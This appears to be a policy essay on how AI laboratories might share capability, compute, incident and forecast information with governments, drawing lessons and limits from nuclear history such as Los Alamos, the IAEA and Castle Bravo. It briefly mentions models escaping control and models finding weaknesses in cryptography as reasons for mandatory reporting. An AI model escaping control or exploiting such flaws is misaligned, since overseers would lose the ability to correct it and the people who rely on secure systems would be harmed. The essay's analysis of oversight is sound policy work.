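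In 1942 a Soviet physicist noticed that papers on fission were missing and inferred that the Americans had a bomb program. In 2026 rivals learned from the announcements alone that an AI model could find weaknesses in current cryptography, which may help them decide what to look for. Complete silence would have been worse for defenders, who need years to replace old systems and had to know that this was urgent. Announcing the danger while withholding the methods was a reasonable compromise, but officials could have agreed on one message first. Replacement standards also already existed, an advantage officials can't count on next time.

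### What laboratories would have to report

The June order did not require the companies to report their discovery, and a mathematical result that has harmed nobody would not normally be an incident under California's law. A formal agreement would have to specify what to report, and most of that list depends on the policies in question.

| What laboratories know | What governments need it for | What governments get in December 2026 |
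|---|---|---|
| What unreleased models can do | Preparing defenses and estimating what rivals may soon be able to do | Cyber abilities, if a company volunteers them, and risk summaries in California |
| Compute used and gains in efficiency | Setting thresholds and export controls | Published figures, and EU notices for large models |
| Thefts and distillation | Keeping abilities from spreading | Mostly voluntary reports |
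| Incidents | Learning how models escape control | Reports under state and EU law |
| Forecasts for coming models | Acting before an ability exists | What companies choose to publish |

California's law counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. This is a surprising gap for non-proliferation, where the theft itself matters because the thief can run the model from then on. A nuclear plant that lost enough plutonium for a bomb would have to report the loss even if no one had been hurt.

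Forecasts are harder to specify, because a company can make one so vague that it never turns out wrong. Governments could ask for probabilities and score them afterward. The simplest method, the Brier score, gives each forecast a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A laboratory that gave its next model a 70 percent chance of passing some test would get a penalty of 0.09 if the model passed and 0.49 if it failed. Always answering 50 percent gives a penalty of 0.25, so a laboratory that averaged more than that over many forecasts would be adding nothing. American analysts kept predicting a Soviet bomb for 1953, and their forecasts faced no such check until the United States detected debris from the first Soviet test in 1949.

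### Who should know, and when

At present the NSA, CAISSI, the state offices and the European Commission may each hold different parts of what AI laboratories have disclosed. American officials had a similar problem in the 1940s, when diplomats confronted the Soviet Union without knowing how few bombs their own country had. Congress was better placed because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of both chambers "fully and currently informed". A similar arrangement for AI could send every report to one technically competent office and give a few members of Congress the right to see them all. It would also need a rule for informing allies, who use the same software and might otherwise learn of a danger from a press release.

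The timing of reports matters more for AI than it did for plutonium. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls by about 14 percent in 30 days and 36 percent in 90. A quarterly summary may therefore describe an ability that others can already reproduce with about a third less compute. Presidents approved American nuclear tests in advance, so the government knew what its laboratories were about to try. A comparable rule for AI would require laboratories to notify the government before a large training run and again when staff start using the model, because a model can find flaws in encryption or help build its successor long before release.

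### How much access, and who checks

A written summary contains only what the company noticed and decided to include. Officials who can use the model can run their own tests, but its safeguards may hide some of its abilities. If the company removes the safeguards and lets testers retrain the model, the tests come closer to showing what a thief could do with stolen weights, although even good tests can miss an ability. Inspectors need a laboratory's internal records to learn how much compute it uses or how much of its research is done by AI. The Atomic Energy Commission could get the equivalent of all this from Los Alamos because it owned the plant and paid the staff.

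Someone also has to check the company's results and the government's interpretation of them. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and designers at each laboratory came to review the other's work. AI companies already compete, but they do not normally see each other's unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in current cryptography, which is some evidence that the danger is real, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. Britain also confirmed the discovery, but its agency works closely with the NSA, so its check may not have been fully independent. The outside assessors Liu proposes would provide a more regular check.

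### Protection and something in return

A company that reports a frightening result risks lawsuits, a fall in its share price and new rules. Federal law already lets agencies withhold confidential business information from the public, and officials who leak trade secrets can face prosecution. A reporting law could also bar regulators from punishing a company just for admitting a problem. American pilots have had similar protection since the 1970s. They can report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, which waives the penalty for many unintentional violations reported within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and an AI version would need similar exceptions so that companies couldn't escape responsibility by reporting a problem.

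Companies would also need clear permission to share safety information with one another, because competitors who agree to delay products may break antitrust law. Nuclear laboratories did not need this permission, because the government was their only customer for weapons. The government also controlled what they could publish, through the Restricted Data classification. A similar rule for AI would give officials power over commercial research with uses far beyond weapons.

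The government can offer companies information they could not get alone. One example is the September warning about Chinese distillation, which *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) attributes to the NSA, CISA and the FBI. An intelligence agency may know who is behind the suspicious questions that a laboratory sees arriving from thousands of accounts. The June order also provides for a Treasury-led clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find software flaws and distribute patches. But developers see the NSA's secret assessments of AI models only when officials consider that appropriate, and a company that gives up a model for 30 days and hears nothing back has less reason to do it again.

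### What sharing could cost

A competitor who learned a method that makes training much cheaper might not need to steal anything else. Officials can reduce this risk by asking for results without methods, much as nuclear inspectors can confirm a fact about a warhead without seeing its design. To adjust a compute threshold, officials need to know that a company now gets the same performance from a sixth of the compute, but not how. They need details only when they have reason to doubt the figure.

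Every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Suppose each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of passing a secret on, which is roughly the upper limit for the share of spies in the Manhattan Project. With n recipients, the chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.999^n, or about 5 percent for 50 people and 63 percent for 1,000. The exact rate is a guess, but the calculation is a reason to give full details only to a small office, share only conclusions with everyone else, and keep the list of trusted partners short.

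A government may also misuse what it learns. The NSA could use weaknesses in cryptography to spy on other countries before warning them, which helps explain the unease in Europe. The agency once lost control of a tool it had developed to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Hackers published the tool in 2017, and a month later attackers used it in the WannaCry worm, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. An agency that both attacks and defends computer systems has a conflict of interest every time a company reports a flaw. The usual remedy is to let other agencies help decide whether to disclose the flaw, and the June order names several. But outsiders can't tell how much influence those agencies have while the framework remains secret.

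Regulators who depend on companies for information may come to see problems as the companies do. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power while also regulating its safety. Critics accused it of neglecting safety, and Congress split the two jobs in 1974. An AI agency would face more pressure, because companies can hire away its best people and could threaten to stop cooperating with a voluntary program. Mandatory reporting would remove the threat to stop cooperating, but it would not give the agency its own expertise.

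### Whether company staff can speak freely

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Szilard's 1945 petition had 70 signatures, and the Army kept it from reaching Truman. The 2026 letter shows that many staff felt able to ask publicly for something that could slow their employers down.

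Signing the letter was a fairly easy test of candor, however. People who sign together are harder to punish, and the heads of several of the signers' companies supported a slowdown within two months. A letter asking for a policy can also leave out what a government most needs, such as the results of a failed safety test. Employees who disclosed such results would risk being fired and sued. Many also own shares whose value could fall if officials took their warnings seriously.

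Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger stayed at the company, so at least some employees can say alarming things without leaving. But he was giving a general opinion, and an employee who accused the company of hiding a specific danger might not fare as well.

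David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. Officials who used the reports would have benefited from hearing Robinson's doubts while he was still working on the reports and could point to the evidence.

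That month Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Former employees can speak more freely if their contracts allow it. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped these agreements in 2024 after Vox reported on them. People who leave also lose access to new models and results, so their knowledge soon goes out of date. If many cautious employees followed Bengio's advice, governments would hear more from critics outside the companies, but perhaps less from employees willing to object.

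Each year the directors of the American nuclear weapons laboratories assess whether the weapons still work and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing, and the law requires officials to pass these assessments to the president unchanged. An AI law could require a laboratory's head of safety to write a similar assessment, let colleagues record their disagreements, and protect them all from dismissal. This arrangement would work less well than in the weapons laboratories, because the head of safety would still work for a company that wants to sell the model. Staff would also need a way to approach government officials without telling their managers.

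### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation for frontier laboratories. The legislation would require companies to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A laboratory with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

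Amodei's proposal would close some of the gaps in the June order. Evaluators inside a laboratory could see its records and talk to staff, and the waiting period would start when the laboratory uses a model in research instead of when it releases the model. But the order expressly does not give the government power to approve models, so the proposal would need an act of Congress. The proposal would also give officials power over private research that they could abuse, which makes the independence of centers such as CAISSI more important.

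Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had a point, because a leading company was proposing rules for its own industry, and a rich laboratory can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. But the waiting period would mostly delay the companies with the strongest models. Whether the law would protect those companies from competition depends largely on where Congress set the threshold. If the law covered only the few most capable projects, most startups would never have to comply.

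A foreign rival could still use the delay to catch up. At the sixfold rate, a delay of 60 to 90 days would cut the compute a competitor needs to match a given model by about 25 to 36 percent. That might be acceptable with a one-year lead, but a three-month lead could disappear. The employees who signed the July letter asked for an international effort, which would reduce this problem if China took part and each side could check that the other was also waiting.

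## Whether the nuclear comparison holds

People on every side of the AI debate cite nuclear history. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach the most advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, collects these examples and thinks such comparisons are steering policy off course. People who want tighter control of AI tend to cite the IAEA or the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead. As a case for telling governments more, the comparison comes down to this argument:

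1. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI could both cause a catastrophe.
2. The people who build them know things that governments need to know.
3. Sharing that knowledge made the nuclear rivalry safer.
4. The conditions that made sharing work also hold for AI.
5. AI laboratories should therefore share what they know in a similar way.

### Whether the dangers are alike

Two nuclear bombs killed more than 100,000 people in August 1945, so the danger of the weapons was clear afterward, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still forecasts. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) notes that other experts see little hard scientific evidence for a risk that large.

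The evidence of serious danger has grown since then. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recalls debates about AI that could exploit software flaws on its own or act in ways its developers could not anticipate, and notes that those scenarios looked "considerably less hypothetical" by the summer of 2026. Later that year AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. None of this shows that AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war. But the case for sharing requires only a danger that governments have to prepare for in advance, and AI that is better than most experts at breaking into software is one.

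The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI is more likely to set off a chain of disruptions, for example through disinformation, than to cause harm in a single event. It compares this with nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Atmospheric scientists worked out that theory in the early 1980s, almost forty years after weapon designers built the first bombs. The people who build a technology don't necessarily know all its effects, so governments would also have to ask people outside the AI laboratories.

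### What the builders don't know

AI laboratories are the first to learn what a new model can do, but they often can't judge what that means for national security. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI experts understand the technology but aren't experts on nuclear deterrence, while nuclear experts don't necessarily keep up with the latest AI.

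In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it was working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, on a tool to detect when people use Anthropic's models to seek dangerous nuclear knowledge. Anthropic said the sensitivity of nuclear information made the risk hard for a private company to evaluate alone (Salem, 2025, *NNSA teams up with AI company*). Its staff can read a model's advice about bombs, but the people who know whether that advice would work are mostly government scientists, and the law forbids them to tell anyone who lacks a clearance.

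Los Alamos had knowledge of the technology and of its dangers in one place. For AI, the company has to show officials the model, and officials have to tell the company enough about the danger for it to act. A law that only required companies to send in reports would not cover what officials have to tell them.

### Whether sharing made the nuclear rivalry safer

There has been only one nuclear rivalry on the scale of the Cold War, so nobody can test whether it would have gone differently with less scientific advice. Hatz reports that researchers who draw lessons from the Cold War acknowledge this problem, along with possible biases in the historical record. The absence of a nuclear war is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even if the chance of one had been 1 percent in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the world would still have had about a 46 percent chance (0.99^77)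 of reaching 2026 without one.

Scientists also helped start the race. Frisch and Peierls urged Britain to begin work because Germany might get a bomb first, and the same fear drove the American project. But according to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler had decided against an all-out effort by June 1942 because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The American project was not needed to deter a German bomb, and it brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. Later, some advisers also worked privately for weapons makers, as Matias recounts from Wilson's book.

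This history is a problem for anyone who wants AI laboratories to speak up, because a company that tells Washington its next model could decide the balance of power may prompt a crash program. McNamara warns that leaders who describe AI as an arms race intensify the competition and may encourage unsafe practices.

The claim that sharing information helped is easier to defend in particular cases, where one can say which mistake the information corrected. Satellite photographs corrected the American estimate of how many missiles the Soviets had, though Kennedy expanded his own force anyway. Better ways to detect nuclear tests made it possible to sign the 1963 treaty without requiring inspectors. In the 1980s seismologists showed that apparent Soviet violations could come from failing to account correctly for geology.

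Good information did not keep governments cooperating, however. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states' return to deterrence. New START has no successor, the United States is expanding its missile defenses, France plans a larger arsenal, and China tested a missile over the Pacific in July. Yet monitoring instruments are far better now than in 1972, when the superpowers signed their first limits on long-range missiles. The record therefore supports only the narrower claim that shared measurements can correct dangerous errors and can make an agreement possible when leaders already want one.

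### A technology with many uses

Most critics of the comparison focus on how the two technologies differ. In AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn first argue that AI has a wider range of uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the bomb is still the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics. AI has uses across the economy, and they say it is "not a weapon at all". AI might help someone build a weapon, but so might a doctorate in physics, and governments don't regulate advanced degrees like weapons.

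The point about degrees is weaker than it looks, because a doctorate takes years and trains one person, while a single model can advise millions of people at once. But Horowitz and Kahn are right that most AI needs nothing like nuclear controls, and a law that treated every model as a potential bomb would waste inspectors' time. Perry World House, which Horowitz directs, suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on the narrower question of how AI is used in nuclear forces than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons.

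Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nuclear technology has clear lines between peaceful and military uses. A country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. They see no such line in AI, because a model that helps scientists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

Röhrlich replies that most nuclear proliferation crises arose because governments disagreed about where civilian nuclear work ended and military work began, so diplomats, lawyers and technical experts had to negotiate the boundary. Her account fits the record better. Japan built a plant to separate plutonium for its power stations, and much of the dispute with Iran concerned uranium enrichment, which is used to make fuel for most power reactors. The difficulty of separating civilian from military work was also one reason the consultants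 of 1946 refused to rely on inspection alone.

Governments could negotiate limits for AI too, perhaps on particular abilities such as breaking into computer systems. But they would have to distinguish permitted from prohibited abilities within a single product. An inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, whereas a model's ability to defend software can't easily be separated from its ability to attack it.

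Klyman and Piliero would mostly regulate how states behave rather than try to stop the technology from spreading. One of their examples is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted rules for ships and aircraft operating close together. They suggest that states could similarly warn each other of dangerous AI incidents or large training runs. Another example is the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. They also cite the 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, though American officials later accused China of breaking it.

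Their alternative still depends on technical input from the laboratories, because a government can't warn a rival about a training run that its own companies haven't told it about.

### Private companies and public release

In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that the leading laboratories can now change global security faster than states and international organizations can design rules.

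Gibbons compares the heads of these companies to the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. She writes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei can each decide to release a model that others might use to do great harm, though neither can kill millions of people in half an hour. For her, the useful part of the comparison is its warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree.

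A chief executive has less freedom than this suggests, since boards, investors and state laws can all restrict what he or she does. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, whereas nobody can recall a launched missile. Published model weights are more like the missile, because the company can't take them back. Gibbons's lesson seems to apply most strongly to releasing weights, and it would be a reason to require a second decision-maker from outside the company before such a release.

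McNamara worries about the experts because AI specialists have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists in government programs did. Some nuclear advisers had commercial ties too, so governments need a second opinion in both cases from someone with no stake in the answer.

Nuclear power is a better model than Los Alamos for regulating a private company. Most American power reactors belong to companies, which must report safety problems to a federal regulator. Some of the researchers Hatz reviews propose borrowing the rule that a developer must show in advance that its risks are below a set limit. Others look at nuclear liability law, which makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident, often caps what it has to pay, and requires insurance. AI developers would find the first rule hard to follow because they have no equivalent of the known physics and decades of operating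 records that reactor engineers use to estimate the chance of an accident.

In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), Christopher David LaRoche, a nuclear policy fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Ankit Panda also put domestic rules first. They argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. The order of events in 1946 partly supports this, since Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act that August, while the United Nations was still debating international control. But the act also stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information with Britain. A country that starts with domestic rules should therefore leave itself legal room to share information with allies, and eventually with rivals.

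Public release of AI models is harder to fit into the nuclear comparison. Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote in Foreign Affairs that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to such release. The closest case may be the Smyth Report of 1945, but its Soviet readers still had to build reactors and separation plants. Someone who downloads a model has the finished product and needs only computers to run it.

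Export controls are unlikely to close this gap. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that such controls have worked far worse for software and data than for physical goods. Horowitz and Kahn think controls can still give a country some time before its competitors catch up, and that the main question is how to use that time. Nuclear controls also gave governments time, for example when South Korea tried to buy a plutonium plant. For AI, officials would have to learn of a dangerous ability before a model is released, while companies can still fix vulnerable software or keep the weights private.

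### Speed and the missing Hiroshima

Nuclear weapons also developed quickly at first. The first bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. By March 1954 the United States had exploded a device about 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945, so the largest yield had doubled about every ten months. Then bigger explosions stopped being useful. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, about 25 years after Hiroshima, the basic technology was changing slowly enough for inspectors to work with fixed quantities of material.

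Klyman and Piliero do not expect the advantages of AI to level off in this way. That is a forecast, but compute thresholds already go out of date within a year or two. Hatz suspects that the most relevant nuclear comparison may change faster than researchers can publish. A 25-year negotiation is therefore a bad model for AI, but the early work on the test-ban network is a better one. The seismologists who designed it started 20 years before the treaty, so governments had a tested system when they wanted one. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, likewise recommends that AI experts do the technical preparation now, even if a political opening seems unlikely.

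Critics often say that AI has had no Hiroshima to frighten governments into acting together. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the bombings of 1945. Röhrlich considers this account too simple. Several people who worked on early nuclear policy thought the weapons would spread regardless, and it took more than a decade to create the first international nuclear authority. In 1953, when Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA, he was also trying to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military uses.

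The American plan for international control failed 16 months after Hiroshima, so a shared shock was not enough to secure agreement. The shock may still have helped, since Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz reviews, found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed extreme. A disaster involving AI might create a similar opening, but probably a short one, and governments would be choosing among plans that already existed.

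### Castle Bravo and unpredictable models

A nuclear test that went wrong gave the campaign for a test ban much of its force. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of five to six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but it produced 15.

The designers misjudged the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, which fuses easily with deuterium and releases energy. The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute little. But the fastest neutrons in the explosion also broke up lithium-7 nuclei, producing more tritium and more neutrons.

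Radioactive fallout reached several inhabited atolls within hours. The Americans evacuated three of them, and about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The fallout also sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. A month after the test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing.

Nuclear scientists could not always predict how powerful their weapons would be. Critics therefore overstate the difference when they sometimes contrast AI developers, who can't fully predict what a new model will do, with nuclear scientists who understood their weapons. The scientists behind Bravo were some of the best in the world, and its yield was about two and a half to three times what they had predicted. Five weeks later, Koon, another hydrogen bomb in the same series, yielded 0.11 megatons, when they had expected about one megaton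 and predicted a range of 0.33 to 3.5.

The two fields differ more in what happens after a surprise. Bravo's yield was obvious at once, and instruments could measure it on a scale everyone used. Physicists then identified the reaction they had neglected and corrected their calculations. An AI model can have an ability nobody thought to test for, and months may pass before anyone finds it. Even then, developers often can't say which part of the training produced it.

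The warning from the Bravo test applies even more strongly to AI. Governments should ask a laboratory for a range of possible results as well as its best guess. The range can also be wrong, since the yield of the Koon test fell outside its designers' range. Governments also need someone other than the laboratory to measure the result, and they should limit who can use a new model at first in case the forecast is wrong.

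### What an analogy can do without a close likeness

Hatz's review is the most systematic attempt to find out what people gain from the comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English that used nuclear history or nuclear strategy to draw lessons for governing AI, and followed up their references. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations about AI, or only argued for extending existing treaties and laws to particular uses of AI. The 43 that remained fell into four problem areas:

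| Problem area | Nuclear history used | A lesson researchers draw |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a new technology | From the discovery of fission to the American plan of 1946 | Secrets leak, so safety research can't wait until powerful AI is almost ready |
| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Closely matched competitors are especially dangerous |
| International institutions | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Governments should combine parts of several institutions, because no single one fits |
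| Safety rules at home | Nuclear power stations | Regulators need their own technical experts |

Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without a close likeness. It can provide concepts, as mutual assured destruction did for MAIM. One group of researchers combined a model of the nuclear arms race with a model of companies racing for a patent, and found that spending on safety could sometimes increase the danger by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. An analogy can also help people avoid repeating a mistake, and it can make bold proposals easier to discuss. An international monopoly over the most dangerous AI, for example, has at least some precedent, because the United States formally offered to give up its nuclear monopoly in 1946.

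Hatz's review is a poor guide to how often the nuclear comparison helps, because someone who looked at nuclear history and decided that it had no lessons for AI would have been unlikely to write a work that met the review's selection rules. The review shows what researchers do with the comparison once they have decided to use it.

Her three uses of the comparison also require different degrees of similarity between nuclear weapons and AI. A concept requires very little, because a researcher can adapt it. A warning requires a similar cause of failure. China could object to an AI agreement that preserved an American lead, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, however different chips are from uranium. Spies took papers from Los Alamos despite its security, and model weights are easier to copy. But inspectors' difficulty in measuring plutonium stuck in pipes has no bearing on AI. A bold proposal requires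 the least similarity but also proves the least, since the American offer of 1946 failed.

None of these uses can establish that AI laboratories should share information the way nuclear scientists did, but the case for sharing doesn't have to rest on nuclear history. Klyman and Piliero point to aviation, finance and medicine, and cite researchers at Cambridge who listed 55 analogies for AI. Drug companies already have to show regulators their trial results before they can sell a new medicine, and the justification for that rule doesn't depend on a theory of deterrence. Medicine is much less helpful with the problem the Geneva seismologists faced, which was how to agree on a measurement with a rival who might be cheating.
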